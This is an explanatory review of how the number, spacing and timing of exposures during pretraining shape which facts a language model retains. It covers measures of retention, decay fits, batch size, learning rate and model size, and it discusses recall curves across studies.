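# How the Frequency and Spacing of Exposures in Pretraining Determine Which Facts a Language Model Retains

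## How a model meets facts in pretraining, and how memory for them is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Most of the facts it can reproduce come from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it processes trillions of words of web pages, books and code. Some facts appear in millions of documents and others in only one. Whether the finished model can reproduce a fact depends in large part on how often the fact appears and how far apart its appearances are.

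### How training works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a network whose parameters, also called weights, are usually billions of numbers that start out random. In next-token prediction, the model uses these parameters to assign a probability to each token of a passage, given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. Software then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and an update moves all of them slightly that way.

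This procedure does not store facts separately. Training on a sentence that names the capital of Burkina Faso only makes "Ouagadougou" slightly more probable after the words that precede it. The next update, computed from other text, changes the same parameters and may undo part of that increase.

Each training step updates the parameters once, using a whole batch of passages. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move. It usually climbs during a short warmup, stays high for a while and then decays. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained for 1.1 million steps of just under 20 million tokens each, about 21.9 trillion tokens in all. The learning rate rose for 3,000 steps, stayed at its peak until pretraining ended, and fell to a tenth of that peak in the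 next stage. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different schedule, with 125,000 steps of mid-training at an essentially constant rate and then 25,000 steps in which the rate falls to zero. All else equal, a text that arrives during the decay moves the parameters less than it would have earlier.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text. Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, targeted set such as example answers, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Continued pretraining runs more next-token prediction on new text, starting from a pretrained model. Such runs can be very large. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one of about 1.27 trillion tokens, meant to improve the model's Indian languages without losing its English. Experiments on memory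 for facts come from all of these stages, and a result from fine-tuning on twenty sentences may not hold for a run of a million steps on mixed text.

### Why frequency and gap go together

An exposure is one occasion when a model trains on a text that states a given fact. The gap is the number of training steps or tokens between consecutive exposures to the same fact. Developers normally shuffle the corpus, so facts with more exposures tend to have shorter gaps.

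Take a run of 250,000 steps at 4 million tokens a step, which makes 1 trillion tokens. Suppose that 50 documents state a certain fact. The average gap is the length of the run divided by the number of exposures:

250,000 steps ÷ 50 exposures = 5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens.

The 50 documents fall at random points in the run, so the gaps between them vary widely. About five of the 49 gaps would be shorter than 500 steps, and about two would be longer than 15,000. The longest stretch without the fact would average about 22,000 steps, nearly a tenth of the run.

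Exposure frequency can mean a count (here 50) or a share of all tokens. If each of the 50 documents has 1,000 tokens, together they make up one in every 20 million tokens of the trillion-token corpus. If the corpus grows by another trillion tokens of text that doesn't contain the fact, the count stays at 50, but the share halves and the average gap between exposures doubles.

Natural text spreads its exposures very unevenly. Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the first. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the information in web text as approximately Zipfian. Imagine 100,000 facts that follow the law exactly, the commonest of them stated in 100,000 documents:

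| Rank of the fact | Documents that state it | Average gap over 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.5 steps |
| 100 | 1,000 | 250 steps |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 10 | 25,000 steps |
| 100,000 | 1 | no second exposure |

The 100 most common facts account for 43% of all exposures. Most facts are long-tail facts, which each appear in fewer than ten documents. There are 90,000 of them, and together they account for 19% of exposures.

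Real corpora look much like this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open model family, and found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Over 250,000 steps, that would average roughly 1,760 mentions of China per step and 27 of Luxembourg. The counts for single facts are far lower, because Luxembourg is fairly well known and a mention of a country need not state any particular fact about it.

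### Four quantities that experiments confuse

A rare fact in a shuffled corpus has few exposures and long gaps between them. On average, more steps also pass between its last exposure and the end of training than for a common fact. A fact that appears in only one document is seen, on average, halfway through the run. If the model fails on a rare fact, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the cause was the number of exposures, the gaps between them, or the time since the last one.

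Four quantities need separating: the number of exposures, the gap between them, the time since the last one, and when in the run they occur. Three ways of placing ten exposures in the 250,000-step run show that the other quantities can differ even when the number is fixed.

| Schedule | First and last exposure | Gap | Steps left after the last exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed, early | 1,000 and 1,900 | 100 | 248,100 |
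| Spaced | 15,000 and 240,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Massed, late | 239,100 and 240,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Massed exposures are close together, while spaced exposures are spread over training. If the spaced schedule beats the early massed one in a test at the end of training, the wider gap may have helped, but so may the much more recent last exposure. The late massed schedule has its last exposure at the same time as the spaced one, but its exposures come later on average (step 239,550, compared with 127,500 for the spaced schedule), when the learning rate may be lower and the model has already learned far more. If the number of exposures and the time of the last one are fixed, changing the gap always moves the earlier exposures. An experimenter can reduce this problem by keeping the learning rate constant or repeating the comparison at several points in the run, but cannot eliminate it.

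Hubble, a set of open models built for research on memorization, shows how easily the quantities change together. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, memory was generally weaker with the larger corpus. A text with 16 copies has an average gap of about 6 billion tokens between copies in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger. In the larger corpus, the text's share of the tokens is also one fifth as large, and the model has five times as much text to learn from overall. The result is good evidence that copies have less effect in a bigger corpus, but it does not isolate the effect of the gap. In further runs, the team inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training, which changes both when the model sees them and how long it trains after the last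 exposure, and also shortens the gaps.

### What counts as remembering

Retention is how much of the gain on a fact remains after further training without that fact. Its value depends on how one measures the gain. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) includes this invented fact: "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

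The most sensitive measure is the log-probability of the answer, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right words. Suppose that a few exposures raise the probability of "cooled" after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. Its log-probability rises from −9.2 to −3.0. But if "heated" still has a probability of 0.9, the model will almost always write "heated", so someone who read only its output would conclude that it had learned nothing.

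Verbatim continuation is a much stricter test. The tester supplies the beginning of a training text, and the model must reproduce the rest exactly. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) asked for the last 50 tokens of a document. They distinguish this verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which the model retains the content but may word it differently. The choice of test affects how many copies it takes to detect memorization. In the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a clear difference in loss for Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but an exact-continuation test began to show a difference only at 16 copies. Even a model that completes the Zorvathine sentence word for word could be unable to use the fact in any other context.

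A paraphrase test changes the wording but keeps the answer, for example "Zorvathine turns liquid once its temperature drops under". In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote fictional passages, including one about a government of Mars, and tested the model on each passage with 15 incomplete sentences. Five repeated sentences from the passage, five paraphrased them, and five required combining several of its statements. The team tracked the log-probability of the missing words at every training step, so they could see small gains long before the model gave any correct answer.

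Question-answering tests depart further from the training text. A model can answer "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" by stating the fact, but it has to use the fact to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. O'Neill and colleagues graded answers both leniently and strictly. A reply to the vessel question that only restated the melting point could earn lenient credit, but strict credit required the conclusion that the vessel would melt.

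Here, a fact is encoded if a model can complete it in a context like the one in which it learned it. A fact is recalled if the model can give it in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. Current models still encode some facts that they fail to recall. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, repeating the same statement of each fact. In 54 cases, the final model failed every question about a fact under strict grading, but the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of the gain that training on it had produced. A raised probability for one sentence does not prove that the model could recall the fact in answer to any question.

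Recognition tests are easier because they supply the answer. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues had models score a full statement for each candidate answer and took the most probable statement as the model's choice. In any such test, a model can get some answers right by guessing or by tending to agree. The experiments in *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore include both true and false candidates, so a model that says yes to everything gets only the true ones right.

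General loss is a poor substitute for any of these. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made 100 passes over the same documents in continued pretraining. Its perplexity, which is computed from the loss and measures how poorly the model predicts text on average, fell and then levelled off, while factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

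### Why researchers invent facts

Relating memory to exposures requires counting the exposures, which is hard in natural text. Christoph and colleagues counted a fact whenever both of its entities appeared in one sentence, even if the sentence did not state the relation between them. Varying and ambiguous names also make counting harder. A Wikipedia article may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, resolved such references across English Wikipedia and could then list the training steps whose text mentioned a given entity. Their retrieval method was at least 97% precise, while the precision of a search on names and aliases fell as low as 27%. Annotating the corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a current model uses, took five days on eight high-end processors.

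Even with perfect counts, a second difficulty would remain, because common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. A model may be able to infer a common fact from other text, or guess it. Chan and colleagues found that small models asked which of two countries is larger at first choose the one mentioned more often in the training text. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so this often gives the right answer without any knowledge of area.

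Invented facts avoid both problems. The experimenter writes documents about people, companies or substances that do not exist, inserts them a known number of times, and assigns facts to frequencies at random so that the frequent facts are not also the easier ones. The experimenter also leaves some facts out of training to measure how accurate guessing is. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 facts, setting target counts of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages. In their single-language checks, accuracy without any exposures was near chance.

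The held-out facts are essential. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded questions that a strong model could answer without seeing the invented documents. Training on some of the invented events still improved multiple-choice accuracy on events left out of the training set almost as much as on events in it. Part of the apparent learning must therefore have come from style or from overlap between the stories. Invented facts can also be odd in ways that real ones are not. Most of those O'Neill and colleagues used, such as a metal that melts when cooled, contradict what the model has already learned, and models may learn such facts differently from ordinary news.

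Injection alone also does not separate the four quantities. Gaber and colleagues placed their documents at random, so facts with 1,000 exposures also had gaps about fifty times shorter than facts with 20. Chang and colleagues controlled the gap by resuming the training of OLMo, OLMo-2's predecessor, from saved copies and inserting passages ten times, exactly 100 steps apart. Training then continued without the passages. They repeated this schedule at three points in the run, starting from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

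## What one exposure adds and how fast it fades

Within a few dozen steps after training on a passage, a model assigns higher probability to the facts in it. Most of that gain fades as the model trains on other text. Chang and colleagues tracked both the gain and the fading step by step in training runs that included fictional passages.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote 120 passages, which were divided into three groups of 40. The model being trained saw each passage in the first group ten times between step 0 and step 900, with identical wording each time. It saw the second group on the same schedule, but with a new paraphrase each time, and the third group only once, at step 0. Training then continued on ordinary text until step 2,500. Each of the 1,800 test sentences repeated a passage, reworded it or combined its statements.

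Chang and colleagues ran this procedure on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the larger model, the three starting points were steps 40,000 (177 billion tokens), 113,000 (500 billion) and 339,000 (1.5 trillion).

### Measuring the gain and what is left of it

The gain does not arrive all at once. OLMo's training software moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, so a passage keeps influencing the updates for a while after its own step. After 50 steps its weight in that average is down to about half a per cent. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of each exposure and treated it as the peak. If ℓ is the log-probability of the missing words, their two measures are:

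gain from exposure *i* = ℓ(peak after exposure *i*) − ℓ(just before exposure *i*)

retention after *t* steps = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] ÷ [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose the log-probability is −9 before the first exposure, −6 at the peak after the tenth, and −8.25 a thousand steps later. The ten exposures raised it by 3, and a gain of 0.75 remains, so retention is 0.75/3 = 0.25. A retention of zero means the log-probability has returned to its value before the first exposure. The second formula describes the combined gain from all ten exposures, which may fade at a different rate from the gain from a single one.

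Each exposure produced a visible jump followed by a decline, and the jumps accumulated. The jumps were largest on sentences that repeated the passage, smaller on reworded ones and smallest on those that combined statements. The first exposure to a passage added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, even when both started at the same learning rate.

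More pretraining, by contrast, did not help. The copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than the copy trained on 177 billion. The lower learning rate late in the run might have hidden an improvement, so the team repeated the test with the same constant rate for all three copies and still found none. Chang and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining teaches a model more facts because it supplies more exposures, not because the model becomes quicker at learning them.

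### The decay law

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, average retention fell along a nearly straight line:

R(*t*₂) = R(*t*₁) − *a* × log(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

The constant *a* is the decay constant, and a larger value means faster forgetting. The paper writes only "log", but its appendix settles the base. It lists the points at which the fitted lines reach zero, in units of "log(Tokens)", with values around 11. In base 10 that is 100 billion tokens. With natural logarithms it would be about 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single training step, which processes 4 million. The base must be 10, so *a* is the share of the peak gain that disappears each time the elapsed steps grow tenfold. These are the values for the 7-billion-parameter model:

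| Passages | Test sentences | 177 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Repeated | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical copies | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical copies | Combined | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Repeated | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | Combined | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

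At a decay rate of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between the 10th and the 100th step and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th, so forgetting is fast at first and then very slow.

Identical copies faded faster than paraphrases in most of the measurements. They produced larger jumps on all three kinds of test sentence, but their advantage had nearly gone by step 2,000. Chang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. The evidence is mixed, and the two groups contained different passages, so some of the difference may come from their content. In the 1-billion-parameter model at about 500 billion tokens, paraphrases faded slightly faster than copies (0.26 against 0.24 on repeated sentences). When the team trained the larger model with a smaller batch, the two groups faded at almost the same rate. There is better evidence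 that varied wording makes facts easier to recall.

The relation that Chang and colleagues call a power law is actually a straight line against log time, which eventually reaches zero. A power law, R = *c* × *t*^(−*b*), never reaches zero, and it is straight only if both axes are logarithmic. The two are hard to tell apart over a short stretch. If one curve of each kind passes through a retention of 0.50 at 100 steps and 0.25 at 1,000, then at 1,600 steps, about as far as the experiment ran after the last exposure, the line is at 0.20 and the power law is at 0.22. At 10,000 steps, the line is at zero and the power law is at 0.125.

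The points of complete loss are therefore extrapolations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they range from 72 billion to 1.15 trillion tokens, or about 17,000 to 270,000 steps. Even the nearest is more than ten times as far out as the last measurement.

Longer observations give some evidence that the loss is nearly complete. Wei and colleagues inserted texts into only the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, and the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memory of them. This is compatible with the fitted lines for the similarly sized OLMo, which reach zero after 40 to 60 billion tokens for identical copies tested on repeated sentences. The tests could still have missed a small remainder.

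An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) interrupted training to show a model one batch of unfamiliar text, then tracked the share of the batch's tokens that the model still ranked as most likely. The share fell quickly, then slowly, and levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. Larger models had a higher baseline. Showing the batch several times raised the baseline by about one percentage point, while changing the interval between repetitions moved it by about a tenth of a point.

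This baseline is weak evidence that some memory is permanent. A model that had never seen the batch would also rank many of its tokens first, and a larger model would do so more often. In many of these experiments, perplexity on the batch also kept rising after the share of tokens ranked first had levelled off, so the probability the model assigned to the text was still falling.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent curve of how the effect of one exposure fades, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, replacing a few passages with their own documents, and compared the result with the developer's original run. They chose which document of each matched pair to insert by coin flip. For new documents seen once, the gain in log-probability was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to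 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

These figures do not determine the shape of the curve. If each range is represented by its midpoint, a straight line against log time through the first two figures predicts 14% for the third, and a power law predicts 24%; the observed value is 19%. All three percentages are upper bounds because the first reading came on average 495 updates after the exposure, when the true peak had passed. The learning rate was falling throughout, which slows forgetting. The measure covers the whole text of a document, so it is weak evidence about any one fact in it. The experiment does show that at least four fifths of the gain from one exposure had gone after roughly 14,000 updates.

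### Learning rate and model size

In the table above, identical copies fade more slowly in the last saved model than in the first two because its learning rate started lower, at 0.000101 compared with 0.000280 and 0.000237. When all three models used the same constant rate, the decay constants for identical copies were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, and the slowdown disappeared.

In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a search query with a code for the web page that users wanted, so each pair of query and page works much like a fact. They measured the time since a pair's last exposure by adding up the learning rates of all the steps that followed, and used this sum to predict whether a model would still know the pair. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the right page stayed among the top ten answers until the sum reached about 0.29. Half of the pairs had dropped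 out by 0.42 and nearly all by 0.56.

At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, those sums correspond to 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps. Some pairs were followed by 5,900 steps, which at the peak rate would have been enough for the model to forget them. But the learning rate was falling during those steps, so the sum was only 0.30, and the model retained these pairs just as well as pairs it had seen later.

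The summed learning rate at which a model forgets does not carry over from one kind of training to another. OLMo-7B at 500 billion tokens is estimated to lose all it gained from repeated sentences and identical copies after about 25,000 steps. The summed learning rate would then be about 5.9 at that stage's learning rate, ten times the value at which Xu and colleagues found pairs forgotten. The two experiments used different models, texts and tests, and any of these could account for the difference.

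A lower learning rate also reduces how much the model gains from an exposure. Banaei and colleagues measured a peak gain of 0.084 per token for documents placed in the first 4,000 updates and 0.022 for those placed after update 20,000, when the rate was close to zero. The late documents kept 82% of their smaller gain to the end of training, while the early ones kept 21%.

Most forgetting must come from the updates that other text causes, rather than from weight decay, a setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every update and so erodes what they have stored. Xu and colleagues' models forgot even with weight decay switched off. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that with weight decay on, forgetting ran faster than the shrinkage alone would produce.

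The same work gives the clearest figure for the effect of model size. Benchmark questions were inserted into the training of both OLMo sizes, and the two forgetting curves matched once the larger model had been given 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of their parameter counts. Chang and colleagues' estimates are noisier but broadly agree. Their decay constants differ little between the sizes, but the lines for the larger model reach zero later in all twelve comparisons, by a median factor of 4.7. Some of this delay is due to the larger model's lower learning rate.

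Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also found that larger models forget less, in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Tirumala and colleagues had reported that larger models memorize faster too, and the larger gains per exposure in OLMo-7B suggest the same, but Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues did not find this effect. The evidence that size slows forgetting is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it speeds up learning. The largest model in any of these experiments, trained by Xu and colleagues, has 14 billion parameters.

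### Batch size

Chang and colleagues also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each passage then made up a larger share of its batch, and each exposure added more. But the gain also faded faster. At 500 billion tokens, the decay constants for repeated sentences and identical copies rose from 0.25 to 0.31. The estimated points at which the gain would be completely lost came much sooner, and they conclude that large batches help models retain knowledge.

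Converting their estimates from tokens to steps changes the picture. These are the figures for the copy saved at 500 billion tokens:

| Passages | Test sentences | Complete loss, batch of 2,048 | Complete loss, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Repeated | 105 billion tokens (25,000 steps) | 2.8 billion tokens (10,800 steps) |
| Identical copies | Reworded | 95 billion (22,800) | 3.1 billion (11,800) |
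| Identical copies | Combined | 209 billion (49,800) | 3.0 billion (11,300) |
| Paraphrases | Repeated | 234 billion (55,900) | 2.8 billion (10,500) |
| Paraphrases | Reworded | 87 billion (20,800) | 2.5 billion (9,400) |
| Paraphrases | Combined | 759 billion (181,000) | 1.9 billion (7,300) |

Measured in tokens, what the model gained from an exposure disappears completely at least 31 times sooner with the smaller batch. Each small-batch step covers one sixteenth as many tokens, so the difference would be 16-fold even if forgetting per step were unchanged. Measured in steps, the difference for reworded sentences is only about twofold. Part of that may come from how the team restarted training, because the small-batch runs began without the stored gradient averages that the main runs kept.

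Xu and colleagues tested batch size more directly by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with half to four times the usual batch size and changing the learning rate in proportion. As the summed learning rate rose from 0.035 to 0.21, the model kept 67% to 72% of the gain at every batch size. A 4-billion-parameter model kept 65% or 66% at the two batch sizes tested. Each exposure added more with a larger batch and its higher learning rate, but the gain faded at about the same rate.

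At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch means fewer updates for the same amount of text, so the gain from one exposure lasts for more tokens. If developers raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the total learning rate applied per token stays the same, and this advantage should disappear.

### The learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues argue that if the gain from one exposure to a rare fact vanishes before the next exposure, no amount of further training at that frequency will teach the model the fact. The learnability threshold is their term for the longest gap between exposures at which gains can still accumulate. Facts with shorter gaps become more probable with repeated exposure until the model begins to state them, starting with the most common facts. This explanation differs from limited capacity, in which the model fails to learn rare facts because its parameters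 have no room for them.

If ten documents state a fact in a run of 1 trillion tokens, the average gap between exposures is 100 billion tokens, close to the estimated 105 billion for complete loss in the first row of the table. Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ from these estimates and will probably vary between facts, for example with the number of similar or conflicting facts in the corpus. They measured only log-probabilities and did not test whether the model could state the facts in its own output.

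A toy model makes the argument concrete. Assume that every exposure adds the same amount *E* to a fact's log-probability, and that the share of it left after *t* steps is

R(*t*) = 1 − ln *t* ÷ ln 10,000

This share falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in time and reaches zero at 10,000 steps. The estimates for OLMo-1B at about 500 billion tokens were similar (0.24 and about 9,500 steps) when the passages were identical copies and the test sentences repeated them.

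Now suppose that the fact comes up every 1,000 steps. Just before the next exposure, the latest one still contributes 0.25*E*, the one before it 0.17*E*, the third 0.13*E*, and so on until the tenth, which contributes nothing. The total settles at 0.86*E*. The same sum for other gaps gives:

| Gap between exposures | Gain just before the next exposure |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 108*E* |
| 100 steps | 10.5*E* |
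| 1,000 steps | 0.86*E* |
| 2,000 steps | 0.35*E* |
| 5,000 steps | 0.08*E* |
| 10,000 steps or more | 0 |

If *E* is 0.3, a fact seen every 100 steps becomes about 23 times as probable as it was at the start, while a fact seen every 1,000 steps becomes only 1.3 times as probable. For common facts, doubling the number of steps between exposures roughly halves the gain. Close to the threshold, the gain falls much faster than the frequency does.

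The toy is wrong to give every exposure the same gain. In the real experiment, the first exposure added more than later ones. Log-probability also cannot rise above zero, so the gain must shrink as the model approaches certainty. With *E* at 0.3, the 108*E* in the first row would multiply the probability by about a hundred trillion. The toy also takes a curve that Chang and colleagues measured on the combined gain from ten exposures and applies it to a single exposure. On their timetable, the toy keeps 52% of the combined gain after 1,000 steps, while the fitted line for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with identical copies and repeated sentences, gives about 35%. The gain from a single exposure therefore probably fades faster than the toy assumes.

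Using a single forgetting curve for all texts is also a simplification. Eichin and colleagues compared sequences that Pythia had memorized after many repetitions with those it had memorized after five or fewer. Updates from other training text tended to work against the model's memory of the frequently repeated sequences but had almost no effect on its memory of the rare ones. However, the rare sequences were a selected group, because any that the model had forgotten would not have counted as memorized.

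The most serious weakness is the straight line's extrapolation to zero at 10,000 steps. It implies that a fact seen every 20,000 steps would have built up nothing after twelve exposures, whereas the power law from the earlier comparison gives 0.76*E*. Measurements that stop after 1,600 steps can't distinguish the two, so they can't establish that a strict threshold exists.

Shuffling makes the threshold even less sharp. If a fact's exposures fall at random, an average of 20,000 steps apart, there is a 39% chance that at least one falls within the last 10,000 steps of the run. So even in the toy model, many facts beyond the threshold would leave some trace at the end of training, and a few would benefit from several exposures that happened to fall close together.

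Natural training data show no clean cut-off either. Gottesman and colleagues checked which facts their models knew every 20,000 steps, and counted the passages in each interval that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The models learned 8% of the facts with one to ten such passages, and forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000, even though those passages were less than 20 steps apart on average.

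More direct evidence supports the underlying mechanism, in which a model either builds on what remains from earlier exposures or starts again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained small networks on a mixture of tasks. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied it in a burst, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned the task during each burst and forgot it before the next, while wider ones kept part of the gain and added to it.

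The team then trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with 100 examples of an invented comparison task in every hundredth batch. The larger models again kept more of what they had learned between these batches. Unlike single facts, these tasks follow a rule that a model can work out from many examples. If facts behave the same way, larger models can retain a fact across longer gaps between exposures, and may learn facts that appear too rarely for a smaller model trained on the same text to learn.

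## How recall rises with the number of exposures

If part of each gain lasts until the next exposure, a model should recall frequent facts better than rare ones. Studies of many models and corpora consistently show this, and also show that each further exposure adds less than the one before. Researchers therefore usually relate recall to the logarithm of frequency, so that going from 10 exposures to 100 counts as the same increase as going from 100 to 1,000.

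### Early evidence

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on factual questions and the number of pretraining documents relevant to each question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) used an entity's Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for its frequency in the pretraining data. The paper's test set, PopQA, has questions about roughly 11,000 entities, most of them obscure. Models reliably answered only the questions about popular entities.

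In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues grouped sequences from the training data by how often each occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and took 1,000 sequences from each range of counts. The share that a model reproduced verbatim rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Models also reproduced some sequences that had only a few copies, but rarely.

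A later survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), gives two more figures from that work. A model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the text. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, reproduced 40% of the sequences, while a GPT-2 model of the same size, trained on different text, reproduced 6%. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced must therefore have come from memorization rather than a general ability to predict text.

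These correlations don't establish that repeated exposure improves recall, because common facts may also be easier to infer or guess. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may memorize a sentence because the sentence is simple rather than because it was repeated.

### Facts in Wikipedia

With small models and a known corpus, researchers can measure the whole curve. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They built a smaller and a larger version of each of four designs. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the standard design for language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 read text in order and carry forward a running summary of it. For each fact, the team counted the sentences that mentioned both of its entities and fitted one formula to the results:

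probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + *x*)^*α*

Here *x* is the number of such sentences, and *α* is a separate constant for each model. A larger *α* means that accuracy rises faster. The formula gives these values for the models with the lowest and highest *α*:

| Mentions of the fact | Smaller GPT-2 (*α* = 0.084) | Larger Llama (*α* = 0.120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
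| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The first 10 mentions add 22 percentage points to the Llama model's accuracy, and the 900 mentions between 100 and 1,000 add only 12. The model's 12% accuracy at zero mentions comes from educated guesses and from facts that the counting method missed.

The formula greatly underestimates recall for the most common facts. The larger Llama model scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions, but the formula predicts that score only at about 3 million mentions. Judging by the models' overall scores, only about 3% of the test facts were that common, so they had little influence on the fit. The curve also describes groups of facts and doesn't show how a model learns a single fact. If a model knows 40% of the facts with 100 mentions, it may still have learned each of those abruptly.

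In all four designs, the larger model learned more of the rare facts, those with fewer than 1,024 mentions. Accuracy on these facts ranged from 26.2% to 32.7%, and the Llama models did best at both sizes. The GPT-2 models, which are also transformers, did slightly worse than both xLSTM and Mamba2. On the more common facts, accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 88.7%, and in two of the four designs the smaller model scored higher.

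Christoph and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ notably on rare ones. This is true in relative terms, because the best model recalled 25% more of the rare facts than the worst but only 12% more of the frequent ones. In percentage points, however, the models differed more on the frequent facts. Some of that spread is probably noise, because the test included so few frequent facts.

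Gottesman and colleagues found almost the reverse. They trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA. Larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a fact with 500 mentions is rare by Christoph and colleagues' definition and frequent by Gottesman and colleagues'. Christoph and colleagues also used an easier test, in which the model chooses among given answers, while PopQA requires it to produce one. A slight rise in the probability of the right answer can be enough for the model to choose it from a list but not enough for the model to write it.

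On PopQA, models recall common facts far more often than rare ones. The 1-billion-parameter model correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of all questions. OLMo-2, which is the same size but was trained on a corpus about a thousand times as large, scored 74% and 13.9%. Most of the difference between the two models came from rare facts, which make up most of the test.

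Gottesman and colleagues compared several ways of counting exposures and found that accuracy followed the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer more closely than mentions of either one alone or visits to Wikipedia pages. A name can appear thousands of times in text that never states the fact in question. This may partly explain a null result in *MemoReason* (2026), which measured how much accuracy a version of OLMo 3 lost when invented names replaced the real ones in a document it was reading. The loss had no clear relation to how often the real names occurred in the training data (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). But the model was reasoning about a document it had been given, so the result is at most weak evidence about recall.

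A model can still lose very frequent facts. When Gottesman and colleagues ran tests every 20,000 steps, both learning and forgetting became more common as frequency rose. Forgetting rises partly because a model can forget only what it knows, and it knows far more of the frequent facts. A small change in the parameters can also reverse the order of two almost equally probable answers without erasing much of what the model learned.

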